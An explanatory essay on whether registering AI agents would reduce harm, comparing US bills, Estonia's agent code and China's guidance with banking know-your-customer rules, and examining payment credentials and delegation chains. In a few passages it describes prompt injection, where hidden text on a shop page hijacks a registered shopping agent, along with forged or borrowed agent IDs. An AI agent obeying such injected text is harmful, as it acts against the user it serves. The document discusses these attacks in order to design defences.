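# Would Registering AI Agents Reduce Harm? Lessons from Anti-Money-Laundering Rules

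## What it means to register an AI agent, and how registration could prevent harm

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying goods, posting messages or running code, with limited human supervision. Registering an agent means entering the agent, the company that offers it or the person who runs it in a record kept by an authority or a private body. Governments and scholars now propose requiring registration, and they usually also propose that the agent carry a credential, a digital proof (normally with a cryptographic signature) that a shop or a bank can check. They hope that agents with known owners will do less damage than anonymous ones. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the record and the credential establish, and on what somebody does with the information.

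### One order and the parties to it

A woman asks an agent to buy her a coffee grinder for under $80. The agent compares prices, picks a shop and pays with her card. The company that built the agent, or offers it as a service, is the provider. The woman is the user, because the agent acts on her behalf. She is also the operator, meaning the person or organisation that starts the agent and controls its permissions. The user and operator can easily be different. If her employer's purchasing department runs the agent and staff only send it requests, the department is the operator. The shop and the card issuer are gatekeepers, because either can turn the agent away.

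Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, distinguish the developers, who build the model or the software around it, from the deployer, which runs the system and serves it to users. These can be different companies, as when Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its own products. The shopping agent might also hand the price comparison to sub-agents that run on another company's model. Or the woman might download a model and run everything on her own computer, with no outside company involved. So a rule that only requires "the agent" to be registered leaves open whether the entry is for the product (one entry for millions of customers), the operator, or each separate run of the software, which researchers call an instance.

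### Registered, verified, authenticated, authorised

Proposals often merge four things that the shop would have to establish separately.

Registration alone creates a record, but the name in it may be false or missing. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes how this happened with the Model Context Protocol, a leading standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The protocol used a feature that let any program register with a server and collect credentials automatically. This made joining easy, but it produced a large number of registered clients that were anonymous.

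Identity verification means checking the registered name against independent evidence, such as a passport or a company record. The shop learns from this check that the entry belongs to a real woman, but not whether this particular order came from her agent.

For that, the shop needs to authenticate the message. A valid signature shows that the order came from whoever holds a certain key and that nobody altered it on the way. But several agents may hold the same key, in which case the signature doesn't show which of them sent the order. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

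Delegation is the user's grant of limited authority to the agent. The woman allowed a grinder at up to $80, which doesn't cover a $900 espresso machine even if the agent has proved its identity. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that this human granted the permissions it is using. In the paper's example, a user buying a flight could paste a card number into the prompt and ask the agent to respect a budget, but the limit would then depend on the agent obeying it. The paper instead recommends that the booking service store the card and enforce a spending limit. The grant could be tied to just an email account, so a user can prove delegation without proving their legal name.

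Otsuka and colleagues point out that a credential identifying an agent cannot guarantee how it will behave, because the same model can give different outputs for the same input. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore puts claims about reliability in a separate document from the identity credential.

### Where agent identifiers came from

The proposal to give AI agents identifiers dates to two papers from 2024. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, published in January, Chan and colleagues argued that societies could not govern agents without information about who uses them, and where, why and how. They suggested three sources of this information: identifiers attached to an agent's outputs, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. A unique identifier could link an action to the agent and to its user, developers and deployer.

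Five months later, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) worked out the design. Each ID contains an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes such as the deployer's name, test results or past incidents. It belongs to one instance of a system, because two instances can behave quite differently if they have different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of them. Aircraft are already identified this way, and the tail number of a Boeing 747 leads to that particular plane's maintenance history. The paper also describes how an attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one in a trusted company's name, or attach somebody else's genuine ID to his own agent.

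Neither paper called for a general duty to register. *IDs for AI Systems* recommended "limited experimentation", with services still open to agents that have no ID. At most, it suggested that governments could require IDs at certain highly consequential services, for example when an AI system makes a large financial transaction. A follow-up, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), made the link to a legal person more explicit. It defines "identity binding" as authenticating an identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate and a registry link a car to a driver. The identity need not be public. A trusted party could hold it for use in legal action, or the credential could reveal only that some real person is responsible.

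### Four routes from identity to less harm

An identity reduces harm only if someone acts on it or expects that someone will. There seem to be four ways this can happen, each with different requirements.

The simplest way registration could prevent harm is by letting a shop refuse orders from agents that show no valid credential. For this to work, the shop has to recognize that it is dealing with an agent. That is getting harder because, as South observes, agents that operate a web browser through its visual interface, as a person would, bypass the controls that services place on their programming interfaces. The credential also has to resist forgery, and the shop has to be willing to lose the sale. Its competitors have to refuse too, or the agent will buy elsewhere. Most importantly, the harmful agents have to be the ones without credentials. A fraudster can still buy by registering or borrowing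 an ID, although Chan and colleagues think that owners may hesitate to lend theirs because a borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation. They add that it seems difficult to stop someone with a valid ID from buying something and passing it on, as adults do when they buy alcohol for minors.

Registration could deter someone from running a scam agent if they believe that the agent can be traced to them, that the authorities would trace it, and that the penalty would outweigh the takings. *IDs for AI Systems* describes a user whose agent creates sub-agents at several deployers to place scam phone calls. The telephone company logs every sub-agent's ID, and because each ID points back to the original agent, the police find the user. The paper acknowledges that the IDs might only save time, since police could also ask internet providers to trace the network addresses. It adds that the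 scammer could pick a deployer that issues no IDs, unless the telephone company required one before connecting the call. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that everyone who runs an agent risks some liability, so even honest users will prefer, other things equal, that their agents' actions be hard to trace to them.

Suppose instead that nobody means any harm, but the grinder agent gets stuck in a loop and places the same order at two hundred shops. If one shop blocks it, the other 199 won't know. If the agent shows the same ID everywhere, the shops can report it to the provider, which can shut the agent down or revoke its credential so that services stop accepting it. For this to work, the provider must read the reports and be able to halt the agent, services must check for revocation before the damage is done, and the operator must not be able to get a new credential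 immediately. Any sub-agents must stop too, and in 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining when an agent had created one. This approach doesn't require anyone's legal name. A pseudonymous ID with a responsive contact would be enough, which matters for privacy and cost. The approach fails when the user runs the agent on her own machine and there is no deployer to contact.

Finally, registration can help a victim find a defendant. Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for tying each action of an AI to some human principal, and they treat it as the precondition for asking whether anyone was at fault. But identifying the principal doesn't guarantee compensation. The principal may live in another jurisdiction, have no money, be dead or be impossible to locate. The victim also needs evidence that the agent caused the loss, a law that holds the principal liable, and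 a loss large enough to justify a lawsuit. Even a successful claim only shifts the loss to someone else. Total harm falls if the prospect of paying makes providers and operators more careful, which is more likely with a solvent company than with a thief.

### The banking model

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules use several of these routes at once. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets the international standard. Its first recommendations, issued in 1990, dealt with drug money. More than 180 countries have endorsed its standards. FATF (2012), *The FATF Recommendations*, sets out the current framework and was last amended in June 2026.

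Suppose a man who runs fake web shops wants to deposit the money he makes. The bank must identify him and verify his identity from reliable, independent documents. If he opens the account for a company, the bank must identify the company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. A bank that cannot complete these know-your-customer (KYC) checks must refuse the account.

Once he is a customer, the bank monitors whether his transactions fit what it knows about him. If he runs a bakery, for example, receiving large sums from abroad and forwarding them the same afternoon would not fit. If the bank suspects that the money comes from crime, it must promptly file a suspicious activity report with the country's financial intelligence unit, and it must not tell him. The Council of Europe's *Financial Intelligence Units* describes such a unit as an intermediary between private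 firms and law enforcement. It receives reports, analyses them together with other financial and administrative data, and passes on the results. Some units can also suspend a transaction.

Police and prosecutors then investigate. They can use the bank's records, which under the FATF standard must go back at least five years and be detailed enough to reconstruct individual transactions. Finally, the authorities freeze and confiscate the money, in some cases without a conviction. Identifying the customer is the first step in this process, and the steps between it and confiscation require a good deal of human judgement. Researchers dispute how much laundering the process stops.

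People who design rules for agents look to anti-money-laundering rules because the state already makes private gatekeepers tie transactions to persons worldwide, and an agent that shops will run into those gatekeepers anyway. Arbel and colleagues liken thin identity to KYC. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* calls the identity layer the equivalent of customer due diligence and derives the phrase "know your agent" from it. Companies that sell identity products have taken up the phrase. One of them, Entrust, presents it in *What is Know Your Agent (KYA)?* as an extension of KYC to bots and AI systems, and concedes that no rule yet requires it.

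The name borrows only the first step of the banking sequence, but some versions go further. The five checks in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) include what the agent is able to do, what it is permitted to do, and who can pause it, revoke its permissions or dispute its actions. The paper also adds continuous monitoring, because agents change tools and models. Even within finance, the banking rules fit agents awkwardly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, notes that KYC and AML rules assume a human account holder, so it is unclear who the customer is when an agent controls a wallet and trades by itself. The survey would require the deployer to pass KYC when it launches the agent and the company that runs the infrastructure to monitor transactions. It would treat the agent itself as only an automated process.

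### How an agent differs from a bank's customer

If a shop blocks an AI agent, its operator can start another in seconds, whereas a person whose bank closes their account cannot easily become someone else. Arbel and colleagues say that launching a new instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. The technical design in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. A ban on an agent will therefore last only if the agent's identifier leads back to a person or company that is hard to replace.

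An agent's behavior can also change when its owner is honest. A shop's web page might contain hidden instructions that the grinder agent treats as its user's (an attack known as prompt injection), and the agent would then order the wrong thing even though it is registered and its owner verified. KYC has no real counterpart to this problem, because a customer remains the same person after passing the check.

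Speed is another difference. Much of the AML sequence happens after the transaction, which is tolerable when the aim is to trace money that criminals have already made. Chan and colleagues warned that an agent may take several consequential steps before any human notices, and the harm may be complete by the time an analyst opens the report. Limits enforced when an agent places an order, such as the $80 cap, therefore probably matter more here than they do in banking.

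Many agents never handle money. An agent that floods a forum, places threatening phone calls or breaks into a network may not use a bank or leave any proceeds to freeze. The forum, telephone company or hosting firm would have to act as the gatekeeper, and the closest equivalent to confiscation would be revoking the agent's credential.

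## What current laws and bills would require

American legislators and the governments of Estonia and China have all put forward rules on agent identity since May 2026. News coverage tends to call every one of them registration. But they ask different people to do different things, and some create no register at all. A reader can find out what a text would do by putting the same six questions to it:

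1. Who has to register?
2. What does anyone verify?
3. Who must check the record or the credential?
4. What happens to an agent that has neither?
5. Who can revoke it?
6. What sanction follows a breach?

The KYC rules for bank accounts cover all six. In particular, the bank must refuse a customer it can't check, can close the account later, and risks a fine if it skips the checks. Proposals for agents often leave out one or two of the six, or make optional what is mandatory for banks.

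### The AI AGENT Act

On 29 June 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It is mainly a competition bill. Warner's office argues in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026) that dominant platforms could otherwise shut out rival companies' agents and steer customers towards their own products. The draft would require every large platform to maintain an interface through which a customer's chosen agent can shop, post and change account settings on the same terms as the customer. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. In exchange, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, before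 the agent uses the interface.

So registration is the price of entry to one particular door. Nothing in the draft makes it illegal to run an unregistered agent elsewhere.

What the bill would require of the woman who wants a coffee grinder depends on how she runs her agent and where she shops. If she uses a company's agent on a big marketplace, only the company would have to register. If she runs the software on her own computer, she would count as a provider herself, because the draft's definition includes users who operate an agent on their own behalf. She would then have to register with a federal agency before her agent could use the marketplace's interface. The bill wouldn't apply if she bought from a small kitchenware shop.

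Even on the big platforms, the bill would not cover some agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and deal with the platform as if they were the user. Its drafters assumed that agents would connect through a separate channel. The draft also covers only a "custodial user agent", which the user must have expressly authorised to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". An agent built to pass for a human doesn't fit that description, so it seems that nobody would have a duty to register it.

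**What the register would contain.** The registration clause in Senator Warner's draft requires the provider to register, but mentions no entry for each agent, running instance or user. This is narrower than the registry of trusted, secure AI agents described in the Warner press release. It is also narrower than the one DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) describes, which would track which agents users have designated. A shop that looked up the grinder agent would find a company, which is useful for complaints, but not which of the company's million customers had sent the order. To identify the customer, the shop would need the delegation credential, which the draft leaves to later rules and standards.

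The FTC might also know little about the company. The draft lets the agency accept self-attestation, in which the provider declares that it meets the terms. The FTC or a recognised certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. Access depends on registration, and the text doesn't require the provider to wait for the evaluation, so an agent could apparently operate for almost six months on its provider's word. The draft also has no counterpart to a bank's KYC checks. The FTC could add one in the detailed regulations, which it would have a year to write.

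Certification is the more demanding route. The FTC could recognise independent bodies that publish standards for agents and periodically assess whether providers meet them. A certificate in good standing would create a rebuttable presumption that the provider complies with the agent's legal duties, so in a dispute the FTC would assume compliance unless someone produced evidence against it. Honest providers would therefore have a reason to pay for an assessment, but dishonest ones would have a reason to seek out a lax certifier. The draft bars any body that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, although a certifier could still get all of its revenue from the industry as a whole.

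The provider "shall" register, but the platform "may" deny access to an agent whose provider has not, so a platform that prefers the extra sales could let the agent in. A platform may also refuse an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity, or one whose user has withdrawn consent.

Large platforms have one real security duty, which is to set privacy and security standards for agents, to the extent a threat requires it, and report suspected violations to the FTC. But if a platform turns away an agent under those standards, it must report its reasons to the FTC and give them to the provider. The provider then gets time to fix the problem (14 days, still in brackets in the draft) and can appeal to the FTC, which may order the platform to admit the agent if the refusal was arbitrary. The platform can keep the agent out while the provider fixes the problem. These rules make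 sense in a competition bill, since a platform can easily use "security" as an excuse to exclude a rival, but they also create more paperwork for refusing a suspicious agent than for admitting it.

**Revocation and penalties.** Three parties could cut an agent off. The user could withdraw her delegation, and the FTC would have to set up an easy way to do so that promptly notifies the platform. The platform could end access on the grounds above. The FTC could deregister the provider, which would presumably shut out the agents of all its customers. A breach of the Act would count as a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. When setting a fine, the FTC would have to treat each affected user as a separate violation, so one faulty update reaching 10,000 people would count as 10,000 violations, a serious threat to a company with assets to lose.

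But the duties behind these penalties mostly protect the user. The agent must keep her data safe, follow her directions, avoid foreseeable harm to her and never profit at her expense. It must log its actions for her in real time, and it cannot delegate her authority to another company's agent without her specific permission. An agent that obeys a user's instruction to claim refunds for parcels that actually arrived is following her directions and keeping her data safe. It may have breached the general duty to act as a prudent person would, but that is arguable. The draft allows deregistration only for a breach of these duties, so the provider could stay on the register even after the platform shut the agent out for repeated fraud.

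For harm to outsiders, the bill would instead require the FTC to convene a working group within 180 days. Financial regulators, the Attorney General and other officials would develop proposals to address losses that agents cause to businesses and government through fraud, misuse or honest mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill leaves open who pays when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority, for example by booking a far more expensive hotel than the user had in mind. The bill also doesn't say when an agent can legally bind its user. The hotel could use a register to find out whom to sue, but it still wouldn't know whether it would win.

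### Whether the technology exists

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman regards the release of only a discussion draft as a tacit admission that nobody yet has the technical means to govern agents as the text specifies. She lists what is missing: reliable records of what an agent did and why, a switch that lets the user withdraw consent, and security and privacy controls better than the best available today. The reasoning an agent writes out as it works is not a reliable account of why it acted. When several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to the one responsible.

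Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July despite these problems. Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of that version describes the same registration, certification and deregistration scheme.

Some of this goes beyond what the draft requires. The draft requires records of actions, which are much easier to keep than records of reasons because every order through the interface already passes through the platform's systems. Withdrawing an agent's access is also simpler than stopping the agent, because the platform only has to refuse the credential, even if the software keeps running.

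Goodman's objection seems strongest against the loyalty duty. Suppose the agent buys a $79 grinder when a better one costs $60. The seller may be paying the provider a commission, or the agent may have thought the woman would like the colour. The purchase would look the same in the log either way. Goodman notes that a plausible but mistaken guess about a user's wishes may be hard to tell apart from self-dealing. A certifier has the same difficulty, because it can vouch only for what it can test, and the FTC would struggle to deregister anyone for disloyalty it couldn't establish.

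Goodman doesn't think the gap is fatal, since Congress could speed up the technology's development by supporting standards and independent auditing. The draft Act would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) 180 days to identify or write standards for delegation credentials, for checking an agent's identity and registration status, and for real-time revocation. The Act would take effect within a year of passing, whether or not those standards worked. If NIST ran late, providers could be registering before platforms had a common way to verify their registration.

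Goodman also has a political worry, that the registration requirement in particular may rely on a more independent FTC than now exists. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Whoever keeps the register can delay or expel a company. Bank supervisors have similar powers, but the AI AGENT Act would extend them to the tools people use to post and read on social media.

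### Two bills without a register

Some other bills in Congress address agent identity without requiring anyone to enter it in a public record. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act relies on disclosure, and the Stop Rogue AI Act relies on what organisations know about their own networks.

The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers software that accesses websites, including AI agents. It defines a "stealth bot" as one that fails to disclose its identity and purpose beforehand, in particular through a valid user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a program to a website. A program's author can put any name in this string. The bill would forbid people to deploy a stealth bot in a way that is reasonably likely to damage or burden a site's technical or commercial operation. It would separately forbid disguising a bot as a human user in connection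 with a generative AI service.

Under this bill, the site owner would learn the bot's name and purpose, but not necessarily who runs it, and nobody would verify this information in advance. The owner could choose whether to block the bot. The deterrent is a penalty of up to $53,000 per violation, which the FTC could seek in court. State attorneys general could also sue for damages or an injunction. The bill would not give the FTC power to write detailed rules under it, so judges would have to decide how much disclosure is enough.

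In support of the bill, the Office of Representative Foushee (2026) says that bots now produce more than half of web traffic and that many AI crawlers conceal their identity or pose as people. A disclosure rule is weakest against the operators of those crawlers. An honest company will put its name in the string, which helps websites. If a dishonest company doesn't, the authorities can seek a penalty, but they must first find out whom to sue, and the bill creates no record that would help them.

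The Stop Rogue AI Act covers agents inside an organisation's own network. The Office of Congressman Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) explains that employees can activate agents and suppliers can embed them in software without the organisation noticing. The bill would direct NIST to write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them, and cutting off their access at any time. The verification is meant to rest on more than "a vendor's word", which is stricter than the self-attestation Warner's draft permits.

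*New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that these standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but that the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. NIST would have a year to write them. Federal purchasing can spread a standard well beyond government, since a supplier may not want to maintain two versions of its product. The bill's supporters include the domain-name company GoDaddy and the network-security firms Infoblox and Palo Alto Networks, which know the problem well and would probably also sell some of the tools for solving it.

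All three American bills remain proposals. Warner is the only sponsor of the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which the Senate referred to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Laurel Lee and two co-sponsors introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (H.R. 9915) in the House on 23 July, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Sabin gives 3 September as the date the Stop Rogue AI Act was introduced, while Gottheimer's office gives 9 September. Sabin also observes that AI bills have made little progress in this Congress. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

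### Estonia's agent code

Estonia instead starts with the person the agent represents. Its residents already have a state identity code, which they use to sign documents and deal with public services online. On 17 June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a proposal to add digital identities for agents, which the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) called "AI ID codes". People, companies and organisations could use them.

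Besides a number, the original idea would have let owners specify whether an agent may only view data, or may also prepare a document or payment, or spend up to a set sum. Michal was concerned that people would otherwise have to give an assistant access to all of their rights, services and data. This is delegation, like the $80 limit on the coffee grinder, and the state would vouch for the person who set the limit.

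*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) describes a modest plan to extend Estonia's existing system of identity and delegated authority to AI agents. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, wrote it in a personal capacity. He rejects the suggestion in headlines abroad that Estonia was about to give bots legal rights. Agents would gain no legal personhood, and anyone looking for a defendant could still trace an agent's identity code to a human being.

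Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), citing the public broadcaster ERR, reported that the first version of the plan would have let both individuals and companies register several agents each. By October, the plan was to start with individuals only, with one agent per person, and the government would see how that worked before going further. A shared register would hold the code and its link to the person, so that the authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting.

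Liina Vahtras, the minister of economy and industry, argues for the code with everyday examples that she thinks show why the state needs to regulate agents. People already have agents read their email, review their bank balances and compare mobile phone plans. An agent can also find a cheap flight, pick a seat and buy the ticket, but the user may give it credit card details to do this, which creates a security risk.

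The examples show a problem, but a code alone would not solve the one about the card. A limit that the airline or bank enforces would help, as in the flight booking that South and colleagues describe. The June plan included limits on what an agent could do, and a reader of the final law should look for those limits first.

According to Daily Baltic, experts warned that the plan could create security risks and fail to meet its goals. Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company that helped develop the state's data-exchange system, wrote an eleven-page critique. One plausible security risk is that services come to accept the code without a signature on each request. A thief who learned the code could then send in his own agent under somebody else's name. Attackers might also want the register itself, since it shows which people use agents.

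The worry about goals is harder to answer with better engineering. Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) says the code is meant to show clearly whether a person or that person's agent is acting, and to ensure that an agent's actions are safe, controllable and tied to a specific human. A voluntary code can show that an agent is present, but its absence doesn't show that a person is acting. An agent without a code that logs in with its owner's password looks just like the owner, who also avoids the effort of registering. To close that gap, the law would have to make services demand the code from agents and find some way to detect agents that don't provide it.

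The limit of one agent per person would force somebody who uses one agent for email and another for travel to choose between them, and it would leave out companies, which may run thousands. But a person with only one code can't easily discard it after misbehaving and carry on with a second, as long as replacements aren't freely available. Arbel and colleagues worry that agent bans can be evaded in this way, and a system based on state identity is well placed to deal with the problem.

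Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026. According to *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026), it would amend the Public Information Act and let people register a unique agent code. Деловые ведомости reported that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. To become law, the bill would still have to pass the Riigikogu, the country's parliament, which could change who has to check the code or what happens when an agent lacks one.

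### China's Implementation Opinions

China's Implementation Opinions of 8 May 2026 call on officials only to "explore" registration platforms for agents. Officials may run a pilot or decide that nobody needs a platform, and in the meantime no provider has to join one. The filing duties in sensitive sectors, by contrast, oblige companies to give the authorities information about their systems. The answer to the first of the six questions therefore depends on the sector.

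Some secondary accounts call the whole document mandatory, which conflates these two things. Another reason for caution is that the document is a set of "opinions". In Chinese administration, opinions normally give ministries and local governments a direction to follow, and they rank below laws and regulations. To learn its obligations, a company would need to look for the sector rule behind each filing duty and the penalty attached to it.

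### The bills side by side

The comparison below uses the June draft of the AI AGENT Act, the July text of the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, the sponsors' account of the Stop Rogue AI Act, and the Estonian plan as narrowed in October.

| | AI AGENT Act | Stop Rogue AI Act | Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Estonia's agent code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers? | Agent providers, including users who run their own agent, before using a large platform's interface | Nobody publicly; organisations keep an inventory of agents on their own systems | Nobody; bots disclose identity and purpose to the site | Individuals who choose to, one agent each |
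| What does anyone verify? | Compliance with duties to the user, initially perhaps by self-attestation | Who built and operates each agent | Nothing in advance | The link between the code and a person |
| Who must check? | Platforms above 50 million US users may refuse unregistered agents, but need not | Federal agencies and contractors; voluntary for most others | Nobody | The authorities can look up the person; the June announcement put no duty on shops or banks |
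| What happens to the unregistered? | They have no right to use the interface; they can still operate elsewhere | The organisation decides | The site may block an undisclosed bot | No consequence announced in June |
| Who can revoke? | The user, the platform and the FTC, each in a different way | The organisation | Nobody, since there is no credential | Not specified in June |
| What sanction follows? | Deregistration, and fines that count each affected user separately | Probably lost federal contracts | Up to $53,000 per violation; state lawsuits | None announced in June |
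| Status | In Senate committee since 21 July 2026 | Introduced in the House in September 2026 | In House committee since 23 July 2026 | Cabinet approval on 12 November 2026; needs parliament |

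## Tying an agent to someone who answers for it

Senator Warner's draft leaves the delegation credential to later standards, but the payments industry already has a candidate, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification that Google contributed to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 defines what a user has authorised. A companion format, Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, provides proof of that authorisation.

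### Buying the grinder, step by step

The agent's software first generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. The woman has her own pair of keys, probably on her phone. At this point a shop could tell that two messages were signed with the same key, but not whose key it was.

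The name comes from her bank, which verified her identity when she opened her account and now signs a credential linking her public key to her. In Verifiable Intent, the chain runs from the credential provider, here the bank, to the user and then to the agent. The bank's signature proves that it vouched for the key, but not that it checked her passport properly, and Verifiable Intent leaves enrolment and key management to others. AP2 also lets a shop rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of a credential from the user. In that case, the link to the woman may exist only in the provider's customer records.

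She then asks the agent to buy a grinder for under $80 while she is at work. The agent drafts an "open mandate" containing her conditions, but it can't collect her signature in its own chat window. AP2 requires her to sign on a separate screen that runs on ordinary software without a language model. The mandate includes the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the matching private key. AP2 recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows. Her signature proves that her key was used to approve these limits for this agent's key.

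When the agent visits a shop, it can sign each request it sends. Meunier and Major (2026) describe how in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The provider publishes its public keys at a web address and includes that address in each request, so the shop can fetch the keys and check the signature. The signature is much harder to fake than the user-agent string in the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act.

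The shop still learns only that somebody who holds a key published at that address signed the message. Meunier and Major state that this does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The key belongs to the provider, so the agents of a million customers may all look alike. In the minimum version, the signature covers the shop's web domain but not the page or the content of the request. Anyone who intercepts one request can therefore reuse its signature for a different request to the same shop until the signature expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours.

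Suppose the agent chooses a $74 grinder. The shop signs a record of the basket and the price. The agent puts a digital fingerprint of that record into a "closed mandate" and signs it with its own key. A second mandate covers the payment, and the bank checks it before releasing the means to pay. The shop checks the signatures, confirms that the basket is the one it offered, and compares the order with the woman's conditions. If the agent had chosen the $900 espresso machine, this comparison would have stopped the sale, whatever the reason for the choice.

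After the sale, the shop and its payment processor issue signed receipts. If the woman disputes the charge, the mandates and receipts show what she approved, what the agent signed and what the shop accepted. But unlike the banking rules, AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records. It also doesn't specify how an investigator would obtain them.

The last step is revocation, for example if somebody steals the agent's key, though this can't recover a grinder that the shop has already posted. A mandate that lasts an hour soon expires without anyone revoking it. The provider can also remove a key from its web address, but a shop that has stored the old key won't notice until it checks again. Otsuka and colleagues describe a faster method, the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, which immediately notifies every service that subscribes.

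### What the signatures cannot show

An order can pass all of these checks even if the woman would never have placed it. If hidden text on a web page steers the agent to a bad grinder for $74, the key is still genuine and the price is under the limit, so the order goes through. Otsuka and colleagues call this puppeteering and note that the credentials remain valid throughout. AP2 deals with it by treating the agent as a potential attacker and capping what it can do. That works well for a purchase, because the woman can lose at most $80. A similar cap is harder to write for an agent that posts messages or changes files, because one permitted act may do a lot of damage.

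A signature also can't show who was using the key. If the woman lends her agent to her brother, or a thief takes over her computer, the shop sees the same valid signature. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two checks. The agent confirms its owner's identity biometrically, and a cryptographic proof shows that the program now running is the one she registered. In the paper's prototype, checking the proof takes milliseconds. These checks should hinder a thief, but they would hinder the brother less if his sister is willing to unlock the agent for him. They also wouldn't stop the hidden text from hijacking the agent, because a hijacked agent can still be running the program its owner registered.

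It is also unclear whether she wanted this grinder, because she signed a set of conditions and never saw the final basket. Under Verifiable Intent, software enforces conditions such as the amount and the merchant, but the product name, brand, colour and size are treated only as context. If she asked for a black grinder and the agent bought a red one, the order would still pass.

Asking her to approve every step might not help. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn of consent fatigue, in which people who get too many requests click "allow" without reading them. A more basic problem, they write, is that many people give an agent their own password, so there is no chain to check. They think this will continue until the secure method is also the easy one.

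### Sub-agents and other companies

The woman's agent might hand the price comparison to another company's agent, which asks a third agent for shipping quotes. AP2's current version does not cover this kind of delegation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how the link to the user can get lost. The first agent summarises the task, the second receives only part of it, and the third uses a credential that identifies the system it runs on but not the woman. The shipping company can authenticate the request without knowing whether she authorised it.

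Each agent should pass on no more authority than it received, so that an agent allowed only to compare prices can't authorize another agent to spend money. OAuth, the common standard for letting one app use an account on another without the password, handles a single handover well, and an extension can record a longer chain. But *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording who passed authority to whom does not reduce the authority at each step. Companies also describe permissions in different terms, so software may be unable to determine whether one permission is narrower than another.

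Otsuka and colleagues graded ten standards, laws and guidelines in April 2026. They rated only one entry, the related SPIFFE and WIMSE standards, as ready for production. Those standards identify running programs but don't cover what a program may do. They found no deployed protocol that could prove which human authorised an act at the third or fourth handover. In a survey they cite, only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into how agents communicate with one another.

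Researchers have built parts of a solution. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) adds checks to Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents, without changing the protocol. The checks separate the current caller's identity from the authority it inherited, and each request has its own signature. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three ways to record a handover between companies. In two, only the receiving company signs, so a thief with its key could invent a delegation that the other company never agreed to. The third prevents this by also requiring the delegating company's signature. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the agreement among proposals of this kind as "a shared design intuition among a small number of early sources", so a law that assumed shops could use these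 methods would be premature.

The records also have gaps, since existing logs often capture isolated events without showing who delegated what or what the user intended (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, 2026). An investigator might have to match logs from three companies, and no standard ensures that those logs are compatible.

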